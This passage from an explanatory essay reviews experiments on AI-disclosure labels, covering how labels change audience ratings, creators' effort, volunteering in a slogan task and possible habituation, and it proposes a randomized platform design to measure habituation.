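None of these results measures artistic merit. A reader who doubts an article about a policy is predicting that a fact-checker would find errors in it. A poem about grief has no facts to check, so a reader who likes it less under an AI label must have some other reason. The remedies may differ too. A short explanation of AI reduced the accuracy penalty in Britain, but reading about AI's abilities had no clear effect on the penalty for stories in Raj and colleagues' experiments. A newspaper can also regain trust by having someone check an AI-written article, but an AI-written poem still has no human author after someone checks it.

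### What labels do to the people who make things

A labelling law can change the work as well as its ratings, because people know about the label before they start:

effect of a mandate = label effect + effect of changes in the work

In two experiments reported in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues had participants make pictures with an image generator. Some participants expected the audience to learn that AI was used, and most of them withdrew from the creative process and left the image to the generator. The researchers attribute this to a fear that viewers would not recognise the human contribution. People who expect an "AI" label however much they contribute have less reason to refine the picture.

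The audience noticed that the resulting pictures reflected the machine's creativity more than a person's, and judged them accordingly, whether or not they were labelled. Researchers who tested such pictures blind would find that the content itself affected people's judgments and would attribute this to AI, although the disclosure rule had helped cause it.

This may happen less among professionals. Artists with a reputation and paying customers have more to lose from a careless picture than participants in an experiment do. They can also avoid AI, or explain their own part in the work. The result is most worrying for labels that, like the EU's icons, don't show how much work a person put in.

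Some creators may hide their AI use rather than label it. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Drowning in AI Slop* warns that lower engagement with labelled posts could discourage disclosure. If the creators with the most to lose hide their AI use, field studies will underestimate how much a label would hurt them.

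Labels can also affect people who work with the labelled material. Nikolova and colleagues asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help choose a slogan for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, which were attributed to either "a marketing professional" or AI marketing software, depending on the group. Participants said how meaningful they found the task before and after rating the slogans, and at the end they could suggest a slogan of their own.

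The AI label made the task seem only slightly less meaningful (by about 0.07 standard deviations), but it had a larger effect on effort. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, and the label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the overall rate. The researchers report similar effects in both countries in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, but their paper attributes the drop in effort mainly to the Dutch participants, so it is uncertain whether Americans would also contribute less.

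Participants rated the AI-labelled slogans as less creative and less persuasive. Fewer people offered a better slogan after seeing them, although weak slogans might be expected to make people keener to do so. Perhaps they thought a campaign run with AI had little use for their ideas. The study had no unlabelled group, so the result could also mean that people feel encouraged when they contribute to a professional's work.

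Abel and Johnson's experiment suggests the opposite. Among participants who went on to a one-minute typing task, those who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words. But they were copying text so they could read the end of a story, which is different from volunteering an idea. The people who reached the typing task may also have differed between the two groups, in which case the comparison is no longer random. Neither experiment had people work with an AI system for weeks, as many employees now do.

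### Do people get used to labels?

None of these studies follows the same people through months of compulsory labels. Wang and colleagues showed each person only one article, which they list as a limitation. The Kickstarter and TikTok data cover long periods, but the projects, posts and users changed over that time. Visible labels have been compulsory for little more than a year in China and a few months in the EU.

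The penalty could shrink as labels become familiar. People may stop noticing or caring about a small icon that appears on every tenth picture. The British results suggest that even a few sentences about AI can reduce the effect on perceived accuracy. But Wang and Liang found that AI projects on Kickstarter fell behind in the year after the rule began, with no sign that backers soon got used to the disclosures. People could even become more sensitive if, after months of seeing poor labelled pictures, they expect little from the next one.

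Comparing ratings from January with ratings from June wouldn't settle this, because AI and the public's opinion of it also change. A platform could instead show labels to a random half of its users for six months and then switch them on for everyone. On that day, researchers would compare two label effects:

habituation = label effect among people new to labels − label effect among people who have seen them for six months

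If the label lowers ratings by 0.3 points among the newcomers and 0.1 among the others, the result is −0.2, so two thirds of the penalty has worn off. Both groups rate the same pictures in the same week, so news about AI can't explain the difference. To measure the label effect, each group would also need to see some pictures without their label at that point.

Platforms can't lawfully withhold a compulsory label, so an experiment that withholds labels would have to run where visible labels are optional, as they are under California's act. Where labels are compulsory, researchers could vary how prominent they are. They should record likes and purchases as well as ratings, since people might keep rating AI pictures lower long after they have stopped skipping them.
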